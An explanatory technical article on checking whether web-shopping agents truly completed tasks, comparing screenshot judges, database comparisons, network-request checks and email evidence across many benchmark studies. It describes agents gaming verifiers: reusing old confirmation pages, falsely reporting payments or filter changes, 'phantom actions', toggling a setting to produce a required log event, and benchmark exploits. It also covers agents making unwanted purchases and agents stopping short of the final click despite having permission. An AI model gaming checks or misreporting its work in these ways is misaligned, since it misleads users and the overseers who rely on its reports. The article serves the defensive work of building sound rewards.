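Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* and applied it to ten benchmarks. They estimate that WebArena overstated agents' performance by 1.4 to 5.2%. An agent that does nothing can pass 4.4% of WebArena's tasks, because some tasks are impossible by design, with "N/A" as the right answer, and the judging model accepted an empty reply to these.

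Several of the other faults would matter for a purchase:

- The substring check ignores extra text, so an agent can pass by listing many possible answers, one of which is right.
- It doesn't handle negation. "No order has been placed" contains "order has been placed".
- The checks on saved state cover only the part relevant to the task. A program that looks for one K2 in the newest order could miss a toaster in the same order.
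- The judging model can accept wrong answers. It passed a travel time of 45 plus 8 minutes when the reference answer was 63.

An overstatement of a few per cent is tolerable for comparing finished agents, but training could increase it. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited ten agent benchmarks with a tool called BenchJack. They obtained near-perfect scores on nine, including WebArena, without solving a single task. Three rounds of patching fixed the exploitable flaws in WebArena.

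Strict rules also reject good work. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared the official rules of several web benchmarks with human experts' verdicts. When the rules passed an episode, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time. But the rules passed only 55.9% of the episodes that the experts considered successful. In one WebArena task, the rules failed an agent because it gave the right answer, "Acadia National Park", in a full sentence.

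Miyai and colleagues describe a WebArena task that asks the agent to buy the highest-rated product in a category for under $20. The reference answer is that the site can't sort by rating and has too many products, so an agent that bought a product with a 100% rating was marked as failing. Changes to live sites can also break element checks. Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, and that this lowered one agent's measured success on those tasks by 28 percentage points.

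WebArena's checks are still in use. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) keeps string_match and program_html, but takes its task wording from WebArena-Verified, an audited release of the benchmark.

### Asking a model to judge the screenshots

A screenshot judge is a reward model that takes images as input. It receives the task and some record of the episode, and it usually outputs reasons along with its verdict. The developer doesn't have to write code for each task or know how each shop names its page elements. For the kettle, the developer could prompt the judge to check whether the agent bought one Hallam K2 for under $40 and had it sent to 14 Mill Lane.

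Judges differ mainly in what they receive. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* compares two widely used judges. The WebVoyager judge gets the screenshots and the agent's final answer, but not the list of actions. WebJudge gets the full list of actions but not the final answer, which may be false. It extracts the key points of the task, then rates each screenshot for relevance and keeps only the highest-rated few. With the kettle, the WebVoyager judge would have no record of whether the agent had clicked "Place order", while WebJudge would have a record of the click but might discard the screenshot that showed the old address.

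Developers can also use a judge alongside the other checks. *Surfer 2* (2025), which presents a computer-use agent, describes a WebArena evaluation that can combine an address match, a required page element and a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges. Using several checks helps against random mistakes, but it helps much less against the kettle shortcut if every check reads the same final page. Last week's confirmation has the right address and elements, and five judges that receive only that page will probably all accept it.

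### How good judges were in 2025

*AgentRewardBench* is the main test of such judges from 2025. Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 episodes from four language models on five web benchmarks. Six experts reviewed the episodes, and when two people labelled the same episode, they agreed on whether it succeeded 89.3% of the time. The researchers tested 12 judges and reported their precision, the share of episodes a judge marked successful that had actually succeeded.

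The most precise judge, GPT-4o with a text outline of the final page, had a precision of 69.8%, so about three in ten of its passes were false. It passed 83.1% of the real successes, far more than the official rules did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 55.1% of the WebArena tasks by the experts' count, compared with 64.1% according to the GPT-4o judge and 30.8% according to the rules.

A judge's precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds. According to *The Art of Building Verifiers*, the experts passed 356 of the 1,302 episodes, or 27%. At that success rate, the GPT-4o judge's figures imply that it passed roughly 14% of the episodes the experts failed. If it made errors at the same rates on an agent that succeeded only 10% of the time, its precision would fall to about 41%. A developer therefore can't assume that a published precision of 70% will hold at the start of training, when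 the agent fails nearly every task.

One of the judges' errors closely resembles the kettle case. A user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a graphic character on the box. The agent found Cocoa Puffs, added them to the cart and stopped, without ever reaching a confirmation page. The judge passed the episode and stated that the agent had "identified and purchased" the cereal.

Many of the judges also read the agent's reasoning, which misled them. In one episode, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter and failed, but wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. This is more serious during training, because the agent's text then affects its reward. The agent in *Gaia2* that filled its messages with code had learned to exploit this.

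Judges were even worse at identifying unwanted extras. Lù and colleagues had them assess whether the agent had done anything unnecessary that could have side effects, such as buying irrelevant products. When a judge based on GPT-4o mini flagged such an action, the experts agreed only about 7% of the time, so a developer could not have relied on it to penalise an agent for buying a second kettle.

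### How the Universal Verifier works

These results come from old models. *The Art of Building Verifiers* (Microsoft Research and the browser company Browserbase, April 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, which uses a newer model, GPT-5.2, and a much more elaborate procedure.

It begins by writing a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, from the task alone. The model doesn't receive the episode at this stage. In earlier versions, one model call wrote the rubric and scored the episode together, and it tended to invent criteria that the agent had already met. The rubric may contain only what the task requires. For the kettle it might look like this (the points are invented):

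| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Choose the standard Hallam K2, quantity one | 3 |
| Keep the total, with delivery, under $40 | 2 |
| Enter 14 Mill Lane, Dayton, as the delivery address | 2 |
| Place the order | 3 |

The verifier next scores every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and keeps the few most relevant to each. The screenshot of the address form is therefore kept for the address criterion, even if it comes from the middle of a long episode. A judge that reads only the last screenshots could miss it, and one that reads all of them together has to find it among dozens.

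The model then extracts the evidence from the chosen screenshots. It scores the rubric once from the agent's actions and text alone, and again with the screenshots. A difference between the two scores can reveal a claim that the screenshots don't support. When the agent's account and a screenshot conflict, the screenshot takes precedence. The agent that clicked "Pay" and falsely reported a completed payment should fail, as should one that reports an order number that appears on no page.

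A separate pass looks for side effects that the rubric didn't anticipate, such as a warranty the user never requested. The verifier finally returns two scores and a diagnosis of what went wrong. The process score measures how well the agent worked:

process score = points earned / points available,

where only the criteria that apply count. The outcome score is 1 if a reasonable user would consider the task done and 0 otherwise. If the K2 has sold out and the agent reports this clearly, only the process score is high.

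The process and outcome scores would train the kettle agent very differently. An agent that leaves an old address in the form sends the kettle to the wrong house but loses only two points. Its process score of 0.8 is high enough to count as a process success in the paper's tests. An agent that fills in everything but never presses the button gets 0.7. If a developer used the process score as the whole reward, that agent would get most of the reward without buying anything, so the outcome score has to determine the reward for buying tasks.

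For a typical episode with 47 screenshots and three criteria, this process takes 65 model calls, most of which can run at the same time. That is manageable for an evaluation but a burden in training, where each update may use hundreds of episodes.

### False passes and false fails

*The Art of Building Verifiers* tests the verifier on two sets of human-labelled episodes from Fara-7B, a web agent. Microsoft's annotators labelled 140 episodes, and annotators hired through Browserbase labelled another 106. In the table, the false-pass rate is the share of failed episodes that a judge passed, and the false-fail rate is the share of successful episodes that it failed. All figures concern the outcome.

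| Judge | Model | False passes, Microsoft set | False fails, Microsoft set | False passes, Browserbase set | False fails, Browserbase set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

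The Universal Verifier has by far the lowest false-pass rates, partly because it is strict, and it fails almost a third of the successful episodes. That is probably a good tradeoff for training, since failing a real purchase slows learning, while rewarding a shortcut teaches the agent to take it. With the page rates from the earlier worked example, trying to make a real purchase would earn about 0.20 per attempt and the shortcut at most 0.07, if the verifier passed the shortcut no more often than it passed these failed episodes.

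That condition may well not hold once training has selected behaviour that passes the verifier. The WebVoyager judge shows how much a change of episodes can matter. In its original test on 300 tasks, it agreed with people 85.3% of the time, with a Cohen's κ of 0.70 (κ measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect). On the two newer sets, κ was 0.31 and 0.13, although the model behind the judge had also changed from GPT-4V to GPT-4o.

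The samples are also small. Judging from the reported rates, the Microsoft set contains about 60 failed episodes. A verifier that passed none of them could still have an underlying false-pass rate of around 5%.

On the Browserbase set, the paper's claim that the verifier agrees with people as often as they agree with each other rests on labels that annotators gave after reading the verifier's verdict and reasoning. The verifier's κ with those labels was 0.58, and the annotators' κ with each other was between 0.53 and 0.57. Before the annotators read the verdict, the verifier's κ with them was only 0.39, and it marked as failures 62% of the episodes that they called successful.

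After reading the verifier's output, the annotators changed about one in six of their outcome judgements, nearly always from success to failure. Some of these changes may reflect deference to a confident explanation, but some were clearly corrections, since annotators gave examples of failures they had overlooked, and one wrote of becoming more cautious about "rewarding plausibility over verified completion". The false-pass rate hardly changed, from 5% to 4%, so the evidence that the verifier seldom passes a failure is stronger than the evidence that it matches human judgement overall.

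The paper attributes the improvement to the design rather than the newer model. The table partly supports this, because switching the older judges to GPT-5.2 reduced their false passes but made them fail more of the real successes. But the model also matters a great deal. When GPT-4o ran the Universal Verifier's whole procedure, it passed 36% of the failures in the Microsoft set, compared with 45% for the WebVoyager judge using the same model. With o4-mini, the figures were 15% for the Universal Verifier and 22% for WebJudge. A developer who uses the design with a cheap model shouldn't expect a false-pass rate near zero.

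Another difficulty in training a shopping agent is that the Universal Verifier counts stopping at the "critical point", where the agent is about to commit the user to a transaction, as success unless the user has given permission to go further. In one sample task, the agent must find the best men's face wash according to *GQ* or *Men's Health* and then buy it on Amazon. The last criterion in the rubric is to take the purchase up to the critical point and not beyond.

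This rule makes sense on a live site, where every completed test would cost money, but it lets an agent pass a "buy it" task without placing an order. The developer of the kettle agent would have to state that the user permits the final click and change the rubric to require it. The published error rates may also be weak evidence about confirmation pages, since agents that stop at the critical point never reach one.

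### What no screenshot can settle

A judge that read every screenshot correctly and kept track of every action would still have only what the site displayed and what the agent did. If two episodes produce the same screenshots and actions, the judge has no basis for giving them different verdicts, even if the shop saved an order in only one of them.

The smallest possible error is easy to work out. Take all the episodes that produce a particular record *x*, and let *q* be the share of them with no order behind the page. A judge that passes *x* is wrong in a share *q* of these cases, and a judge that fails it is wrong in a share 1 − *q*. No judge can do better than

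min(*q*, 1 − *q*).

When agents are honest and the shop works, *q* is close to zero and the verifier is right to pass *x*. Because *q* depends on the shop and the agent, a better verifier model can't lower it. Training the agent can raise it.

A training shop could have a bug that shows the thank-you page after every click on "Place order" but discards the order if the postcode is missing. An agent that leaves the postcode blank saves a step and still gets the page. A careful judge might notice the empty field, but nothing on the page would show that the order had been discarded. The judge might reasonably treat the postcode as unimportant, since the user never gave one.

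The table gives the verdicts one would expect in several versions of the kettle task. The order history column is for a program that opens the history itself and ignores orders placed before the episode. The last column is for a strong judge that sees all the screenshots and actions.

| What happened | Right verdict | Final address | Exact text on the last page | Order history | Screenshot judge |
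|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent opened last week's order page | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail | Probably fail |
| The agent ordered the copper kettle | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | Probably fail |
| The agent stopped at the review page and claimed success | Fail | Fail | Depends on the wording | Fail | Probably fail |
| The shop showed the page but saved no order | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
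| The shop saved the order but the page never loaded | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | Probably fail |

A good screenshot judge gets the first three rows right because the record of the episode contains the evidence it needs. For example, if an agent jumps straight to an old confirmation page, the record has no screenshots of a basket or a checkout. In the last two rows, the evidence is in the shop's database, and only the order history shows it.

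### Where page judges are useful

A screenshot judge needs only the browser's record, so a developer can use it on real shops whose databases outsiders can't read. The agents in *AgentRewardBench* visited 66 web domains during one group of tasks. Writing and maintaining element checks for that many sites would be a lot of work, and evidence from OSWorld suggests that many of the checks would soon break.

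A judge can also catch mistakes that a record check would miss. An order record shows that someone bought a kettle for $38, but not that the agent ignored a cheaper delivery option or told the user the kettle would arrive on Tuesday when the page said Friday. In the Universal Verifier's tests, annotators had overlooked several failures of this kind, in which the agent took the right steps but then reported something wrong or unsupported.

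How much developers should rely on the judge therefore depends on who runs the shop. On somebody else's site, a strict judge given all the screenshots may be the best check available. In a training shop, the developers own the database, so they can also look up the order.

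## Checks on the shop's own records and on network traffic

A purchase adds an order to the shop's database, but opening an old confirmation page does not. Developers who run the training shop can therefore check for a purchase by comparing the database before and after an episode, without looking at the page.

### Comparing the shop before and after

For the kettle, the check could look like this:

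```
restore the shop to a saved starting state
before = copy of the shop's database
run the episode
wait for the shop to finish processing
after = copy of the shop's database

new_orders = orders in after that are not in before
if new_orders does not hold exactly one order: FAIL
order = the one new order

if order.items is not exactly one standard Hallam K2: FAIL
if order.item_price is not the K2's price in before: FAIL
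if order.total is not under $40: FAIL
if order.address is not 14 Mill Lane, Dayton, Ohio: FAIL
if order.status is cancelled or awaiting fraud review: FAIL
if order.payment is not authorised for order.total: FAIL

allowed = the new order and its payment, one K2 fewer in stock,
          the shop's visit log
if anything outside allowed differs between before and after: FAIL
PASS
```

The line on the item price is needed because an agent that found a flaw in the shop's payment logic could order the kettle for one cent, which is under the user's $40 limit. The check takes the K2's price from the first copy of the database, which the agent had no chance to change.

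The right check on order status depends on how the shop uses its status labels. WooCommerce marks some orders with an authorised payment as "On Hold", so a check that failed every order with that label would reject valid purchases.

A verifier that looked only for the confirmation page would give the wrong verdict in every row of this table.

| What happened | Part of the check that decides | Verdict |
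|---|---|---|
| The agent reopened last week's order page | Number of new orders (none) | Fail |
| The shop showed the page but saved no order | Number of new orders (none) | Fail |
| The page didn't load, so the agent ordered again | Number of new orders (two) | Fail |
| The agent ordered the copper kettle, or two kettles | Items | Fail |
| The agent paid one cent through a flaw in the shop | Item price | Fail |
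| The agent left an old address in the form | Address | Fail |
| The card issuer refused the payment after the page loaded | Payment | Fail, if the refusal arrives before the second copy |
| The agent also signed the user up for a paid membership | Other changes | Fail |
| The page never loaded after a correct order | None | Pass |

In the earlier worked example, switching to this check would reverse the drift. The shortcut would earn 0 and an honest attempt would still earn 0.30 on average, so each round would multiply the odds of the shortcut by exp(−0.30), or about 0.74. An agent that took the shortcut in 90% of attempts would need about 20 rounds to get back to 2%, twice as many as it took to rise from 2% to 90%.

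Episodes that run at the same time need separate copies of the shop, or one agent's order will turn up in another agent's comparison. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* dealt with this by running five copies of the WebArena sites and resetting each one between tasks.

Checking that nothing else changed takes the most work, because a shop's database changes all the time for reasons unrelated to the agent's mistakes. For example, many shops automatically save a new delivery address to the customer's address book, and the check above would then fail a correct purchase. A developer can find most of these changes by having a few people buy the kettle properly and noting what differs in the database afterwards. The check will fail good episodes if the list of allowed changes is too short, and miss unwanted changes if it is too long.

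### Changes nobody asked for

Shopping agents have made unwanted changes often enough to justify that work. In *A Functionality-Grounded Benchmark for Evaluating Web Agents in E-commerce Domains*, Zhang, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents on the live Amazon site using their 400-task benchmark, Amazon-Bench. They separated benign failures, which leave the user no worse off, from harmful ones, such as buying the wrong item or saving a wrong address.

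Between 4% and 9% of all episodes ended in a harmful failure, depending on the agent. For tasks that involved acting on a product, such as adding it to the cart or buying it, the range was 13% to 23%. GPT-4.1, which had the best overall success rate, completed 63.6% of the product tasks and did harm in 15.6%, so over 40% of its failures on these tasks were harmful.

One task was to add a single Coach shoulder bag to the cart. The agent clicked "Add to cart" in the search results, which completed the task, but it didn't notice. It then opened the product page and clicked "Add to cart" again, so the cart held two bags. If an agent buying a kettle makes the same mistake and orders again because it missed the first confirmation, the user pays for two kettles.

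These rates come from a GPT-4o judge that read the agents' actions and screenshots, not from Amazon's account records. The judge agreed with people on 92.5% of 120 episodes, but it could not detect changes that never appeared on screen. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence of how often current agents do harm.

A check can miss unwanted purchases even when it uses the right record. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification*, Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde (2026) had eight agents use software tools instead of a website to fill carts for simulated customers. Their loose measure required a cart to contain at least the wanted quantity of every wanted product, while their strict measure required exactly those products and quantities.

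The agent built on Qwen3.5-35B scored highest on the loose measure, at 66%, but no agent scored above 57% on the strict one. So in at least 9% of its trials, the Qwen agent added everything the customer wanted plus something else. A reward based on the loose measure would have given it full credit for those carts, which is why the kettle check requires *exactly* one order and *exactly* one kettle.

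Another strict check compares the result with a complete end state prepared in advance. τ-bench, which simulates a retail setting, compares the final database with a goal state that annotators wrote, according to Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde. The developer doesn't have to list every forbidden change, but the method works only if the task has one acceptable result. A user who asks for "a kettle under $40" might accept any of several kettles.

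### Rules that fit only one starting state

Developers have good reason to vary the training shop between episodes, because otherwise the agent can memorise which listing to click. Suppose the standard K2 is product 118 in one version of the shop, but in another it is product 204 and product 118 is the copper kettle, on sale at $35. In the second version, a check that looks for product 118 will reject a correct purchase of the K2 and accept the copper kettle.

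*AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens when language models write the checks. The tasks used replicas of office services such as Slack and the project tracker Linear. Each checking program received the task and the states before and after, and returned pass, fail or unknown. The researchers then froze the program and changed the starting data so that the same instruction called for a different result.

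In one task, the agent had to assign the item "Plot B3" to Rashida and leave its status unchanged. The status was "Active" when the model wrote the program and "Dormant" in the changed version. One program had "Active" written into it, so it rejected an agent that correctly left the item dormant and accepted one that wrongly switched it to active. A second program for the same task compared the final status with the starting one and judged every outcome correctly.

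Such errors were uncommon. Nine of the 172 programs that judged every outcome correctly in the original state made at least one error in the changed state. But they went along with bad results when Ning and colleagues used the programs to decide when an agent could hand over its work. The agent delivered correct work from both of its saved starting points in 32 of the 33 cases where the program had judged all the test outcomes correctly, but in only 1 of the 11 where the program had made an error.

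There are only eleven cases, and a difficult task may lead to both a faulty program and faulty work. The study also didn't use the programs as a training reward. In training, an error like the one with "Active" would recur in every episode that started from the changed state, and the agent could learn from it.

### Where the record is kept

A record is better evidence if the agent can't write to it directly. The agent can change a shop's server database only by sending requests that the server accepts. Data stored in the browser is easier for the agent to change.

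REAL is a benchmark with imitations of popular sites, including an Amazon lookalike called Omnizon. It checks tasks by comparing data in the browser's local storage, where web pages keep information on the user's own machine. An agent that can run scripts in a page can usually write to that page's local storage. Even without tampering, an order saved there shows only that code in the page recorded it, not that a server accepted it or that anyone authorised a payment.

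*WAREX* (2025), which tests how web agents cope with injected faults, used REAL's model judge for all 112 tasks on the grounds that it was "more accurate than the hard-coded local storage validator". So a check on stored data is not necessarily more accurate than a judge that looks at the page. The word "hard-coded" suggests that the validator's rigid expected values may have caused as much trouble as its reliance on local storage.

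Many applications have no prepared check, but a verifier can search for the record. *VeriCUA* does this with a second model that runs after the agent stops. This model inspects the machine to find where the application stores its data and lists the task's requirements. Then it chooses how to test each requirement, for example by reading a file, querying a database or taking a new screenshot.

VeriCUA treats the agent's own account as an unverified claim. A completion message can suggest where to look next, but a requirement counts as met only if the result itself has been observed. If the evidence is inconclusive, the verifier abstains.

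The table compares VeriCUA's false passes with those of a judge that reads screenshots and of a checking program that a model writes for each task. All three used the same language model.

| Tasks | Screenshot judge | Generated program | VeriCUA | Share of episodes VeriCUA decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android phone | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 82% |
| Desktop computer | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 78% |

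VeriCUA roughly halved the screenshot judge's false passes. Some of that drop comes from abstentions, which the paper counts as fails. When VeriCUA did decide, it was right on 95.1% of phone episodes and 88.7% of desktop episodes.

The generated programs also read the machine's stored state, yet their false-pass rates were close to the screenshot judge's. Access to the stored state is of limited use if the program checks the wrong part of it. None of these tests involved a shop, but a program checking the kettle purchase could make the same kind of mistake, for instance by counting orders without checking when the customer placed them.

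### What a network request proves

Developers can also record the traffic between the browser and the server, even for a shop they don't run. ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, the audited release of WebArena, does this instead of checking the page. For each request, it records the web address, the method and the response status. The method is usually GET when the browser asks for a page and POST when it submits something. A status of 200 means the server handled the request normally, 302 means it redirected the browser to another address, and codes of 400 or above mean there was an error.

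The evaluator compares these events with the ones the task should produce. It also requires the agent to state in a structured answer whether it retrieved information, changed something or only navigated. This catches an agent that was supposed to look something up but only opened the right page, a failure the original WebArena could mark as a success.

Network checks also let developers score an old recording again without running the website. According to ServiceNow's *Evaluation*, a page of the benchmark's documentation, these checks keep working when a site changes its layout, unlike checks on page elements.

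For the kettle, the expected event might be a POST to the address that places orders, followed by a 302 redirect to the confirmation page. An agent that reopened last week's confirmation would fail this check because it sent only GET requests, and an agent that stopped at the review page would fail because it never sent the POST.

The recorded request proves that the browser tried to place an order, and the status code gives a rough idea of how the server handled it, but neither proves that the order exists. Some servers return 200 with an error page when the card is refused, and others use 302 to send the buyer back to the payment form. If a shop has a bug that discards orders without a postcode, the request and redirect could look the same as those of a successful purchase.

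The request may not show what the agent bought, either. Many checkouts send only a basket number, because the server already has the contents. The verifier would have to reconstruct the basket's contents from earlier requests, so it might as well query the database if it can.

A network check can also fail an agent that completed the task correctly. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* presents Baya, an agent that writes a program for the task and runs it through an API, an interface that lets software use a site's functions without clicking through its pages. WebArena's evaluator may recognise a new forum post by looking for the POST request that the forum's own form sends and the 302 redirect that follows. Baya can create the correct post without sending that request from the recorded browser, so the paper instead graded Baya on the resulting state of the site.

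In training, such a check would withhold the reward from every purchase made through the API, so the agent would learn to avoid a valid way of buying the kettle. A check that compares the database before and after the run would reward these purchases too, because the order looks the same there however the agent placed it.

But comparing only two states misses what happened in between. An agent might replace the user's default card during checkout and then restore it, leaving no difference in the final state. *WebPageBench* (2026) handles this with mock websites that record every action on the server as one of 19 types of event, along with its details. A task succeeds if the required events occurred, so no model has to judge the result. The method requires control over the site's code, so it suits a training shop better than a live one.

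### Capturing the final request on live sites

A developer who tests an agent on a live shop usually wants evidence of the order without actually placing it. ClawBench provides some of this evidence by blocking requests on live sites and keeping copies of them. Zhang and colleagues give a language model the copy of the blocked request, the rest of the recording and a human's run of the same task, and the model decides whether the agent succeeded.

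The published scores date from April 2026 and cover models that are no longer the strongest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest score of the eight models, passing 33.3% of the 153 tasks, while GPT-5.4 passed 6.5%. Sonnet passed 62% of the 16 shopping tasks.

In one failure, the task was to order a Big Mac and a 20-piece box of McNuggets on DoorDash with the fastest delivery. Sonnet filled the cart, wrote that both items were correct and went to checkout. The browser then sent a request whose address matched that of the final order request, but it lacked a required field, the cart's identifier, so it could not have placed the order.

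Checking the fields doesn't always help. In a task on the cosmetics shop Soko Glam, the agent put the right two products in the cart and started filling in the address, but the run ended partway through the street name. By then the checkout page had already sent a preliminary request with the address, city and phone fields still empty. This request satisfied the rule for recognising the final request, so a check on the request alone would have counted the purchase as complete. The judge, which had the whole recording, marked the run as failed.

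The rule accepted the request because the fields were present, though empty. A developer could require the fields to contain the right values, but the case shows how easy it is to mistake a preparatory request for an order without access to the site's server.

For six of the eight models, many failed runs reached the last confirmation step and stopped without submitting the final request, although the agents had been instructed that they had full permission to act and should not ask for confirmation. In a sample of 26 failures by Sonnet, seven stopped just before the end.

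This reluctance could make the confirmation-page shortcut more attractive to an agent that is learning to shop. The shortcut skips the final click that an honest purchase requires, so an agent that often balks at that click earns reward less often from honest purchases, which increases the shortcut's advantage.

Captured requests support fewer of ClawBench's verdicts than its design might suggest. The software intercepted a final request in 111 of 1,224 runs, but the published success rates imply about 215 passes. Nearly half of the passes, or more, must therefore rest on other evidence. The rules allow this, for example when a site demands a phone verification that the agent can't complete. For the two models that people checked in full, the judge's verdicts matched the human ones in 93.5% of cases for Sonnet and 85.0% for GPT-5.4.

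### Comparing what the agent claims with what it did

Logs can also reveal false claims that an agent makes to the user. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde use "phantom action" for an action that the agent says it has taken but that has no matching entry in its tool-call log. A language model picks out the concrete claims in the agent's messages, and the verifier checks each claimed action against the log.

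The phantom-action rate ranged from 5.0% to 15.8% across the eight agents. Qwen3-30B had the highest rate, often reporting progress it had not made. It also made the fewest tool calls, had the lowest rate of exactly correct carts, and ran out of turns in 63% of its trials.

The final cart alone isn't enough to detect a phantom action. It shows whether the kettle is there, but the verifier also needs the agent's messages and the log to catch false claims, such as that the agent added the kettle twice or applied a discount code. An agent could place the order correctly, pass the before-and-after check and still falsely tell the user that it had chosen gift wrapping. If the reward depends only on the shop's records, training does nothing to discourage such claims.

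The log shows that the agent called a tool, but the call may have failed. If the agent claims "I have ordered your kettle", the verifier should look for the order as well as the click.

### How often record checks reject good work

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 episodes that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models reviewed every episode. Two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them, including every episode the models disagreed on.

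An estimated 15.3% of the fail verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval: 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of the episodes the check had rejected good work, and in another 4.7% the task was broken, for instance because a search engine no longer worked.

WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks on ServiceNow's software, did best. Its checks read the records and fields that the agent was supposed to change, and the reviewers found no errors among 24 runs marked as failures. WebArena's mix of answer, URL and page checks had rejected good work in five of 23 such runs.

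This is encouraging for record checks, but 24 episodes are too few to show that such checks never reject good work. Even if 12% of WorkArena's fail verdicts were wrong, a sample of 24 would contain no wrong ones about one time in 20. OSWorld also checks the final state of the machine and its applications, but it rejected good work in eight of 57 episodes because its rules were too narrow to allow for another valid solution.

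The reviewers' error rates also varied, from 7.7% to 20.2% on the 104 episodes that all four labelled.

The audit included only failed episodes, so it could not measure false passes. The false-pass rate matters more to someone training the kettle agent, because false passes teach the agent to take the shortcut. WorkArena's clean result therefore doesn't show how often its checks would wrongly pass an agent that training had pushed to exploit them.

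### Training on audit logs

*AliyunConsoleAgent* (Rong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of a web agent trained on server records. The agent was trained to follow Alibaba Cloud's documentation step by step on the live website, to find instructions that no longer work. Its tasks include changing database settings and cancelling rented servers. Like purchases, these actions are recorded on a server that the agent doesn't control.

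Alibaba Cloud keeps an audit log of customers' operations. For each task with a clear defining event, experts approved a rule specifying the event and details that must appear in the log. The rule covers the period from the start of the task to shortly after its end, because some events arrive late. An episode with the right event gets a reward of 1. Rong and colleagues describe these rewards as having "zero false positives", but they used the paper's 308 hand-labelled episodes to test the model judges, not the log rules.

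For tasks where no single event shows success, two language models judge the episode separately. The reward is 1 if both rate it a success and 0 if both rate it a failure. If they disagree, the developers leave the episode out of training. This pair of judges matched the human labels 96.7% of the time, compared with 91.9% for a single judge.

Every episode ran in its own test account, and software created the servers and databases needed to complete the task. On tasks for one product, this preparation raised the success rate from 33.8% to 84.4%. A training shop needs similar preparation, because an agent can't buy an item that is out of stock.

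The agent first learned to imitate successful episodes, mostly from stronger models. It then practised using GRPO, which compares the rewards from several attempts at the same task. The table gives average success rates on 278 separate tasks, all of which the researchers graded with log rules.

| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Starting model (Qwen3-VL-32B) | 43.3% |
| After imitation | 56.9% |
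| After imitation and reinforcement learning | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 65.3% |

Reinforcement learning added 6.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 9.6). So developers can train a web agent on server records at a realistic scale and improve its performance on tasks checked against the same kind of record.

The results don't show that the log rules prevented reward hacking. The researchers didn't train a second agent with page-based rewards for comparison. The final test also used log rules, so an agent that had found a way around such rules might still have scored well. The best version of the agent came after only 25 training steps, which may be too few for a rare shortcut to become common.

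One of the paper's examples shows how an agent can adapt to an audit log. The task was to turn off automatic renewal for a database, but the setting was already off. Before reinforcement learning, the agent did nothing and failed. Afterwards, it turned the setting on and then off again, which produced the event the rule required.

Rong and colleagues present this as advanced reasoning, and it makes sense if the aim is to test whether the written instructions work. A customer who wanted renewal off would gain nothing from the detour, and would be left with renewal on if the agent stopped halfway. The log event was a proxy for the result, as the confirmation page is for the purchase.

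The kettle check has a similar weakness, because it requires exactly one new order. Suppose the user asks the agent to make sure a K2 is on its way, and the shop already has a live order for one. The agent should buy nothing, but it can earn the reward only by buying a second kettle.

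## Evidence from outside the shop: emails, charges and deliveries

A database check requires access to the shop's database and relies on the shop to maintain it properly. A real purchase also leaves later evidence outside the shop, called downstream signals. The buyer receives an email, a charge appears on the card account, and a parcel arrives some days later.

### Why the agent finds this evidence harder to produce

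The agent can open last week's confirmation page in its own browser with a click or two, even by accident, but doing so produces no new charge or parcel, and normally no email. To get a new charge onto the card account, the agent has to make the shop send a payment request that the card issuer approves. It has no account at the issuer, so it can't add the charge itself.

The difference can be measured with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a signal when the agent bought the kettle divided by its probability when the agent didn't. A ratio of 1 means that the signal carries no information. In the earlier example, the ratio for the confirmation page falls from about 39 at the start to about 1.2 once the shortcut makes up 90% of attempts, so the page then provides almost no evidence of a purchase.

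Suppose an email about a new order follows 98% of real purchases and 1% of the confirmation pages the shortcut brings up (both figures are invented). If the shortcut accounts for 90% of attempts, the email's ratio is about 117. A real purchase occurs in 78% of the episodes with such an email, compared with 3.6% of the episodes with a confirmation page.

This holds only while the agent can't raise that 1%. If it finds a way to make the shop send order emails without ordering, training will favour that method just as it favoured the old page. The signals also share causes. If a shop's faulty payment logic lets the agent buy the kettle for one cent, the email, the one-cent payment and the delivery will all be genuine.

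### Order emails

The shop's software usually sends the acknowledgement email when it saves the order. Many shops do this before they take payment, so the email is evidence of an order but little evidence of payment.

A verifier can read the mailbox through IMAP, the standard protocol for fetching mail, or through the mail provider's own interface. Matching is much easier if every episode uses a fresh email address, because then only that episode's mail arrives there. The verifier still has to compare several details:

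- The order number must match the order under test and must not belong to any order from before the episode. Agreement with the confirmation page isn't enough, since last week's page and last week's email agree perfectly.
- The items, quantity and total must be one standard Hallam K2 and $38. Some emails leave out the items, and the verifier then has to get them elsewhere.
- The arrival time must fall after the start of the episode. The verifier should take it from the line that the buyer's own mail server adds, because the sender writes the "Date" line.

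The time of a confirmation email alone doesn't show that the agent placed a new order, because many shops have a button that resends the confirmation for an earlier one. Checking the order number makes it possible to tell the two apart.

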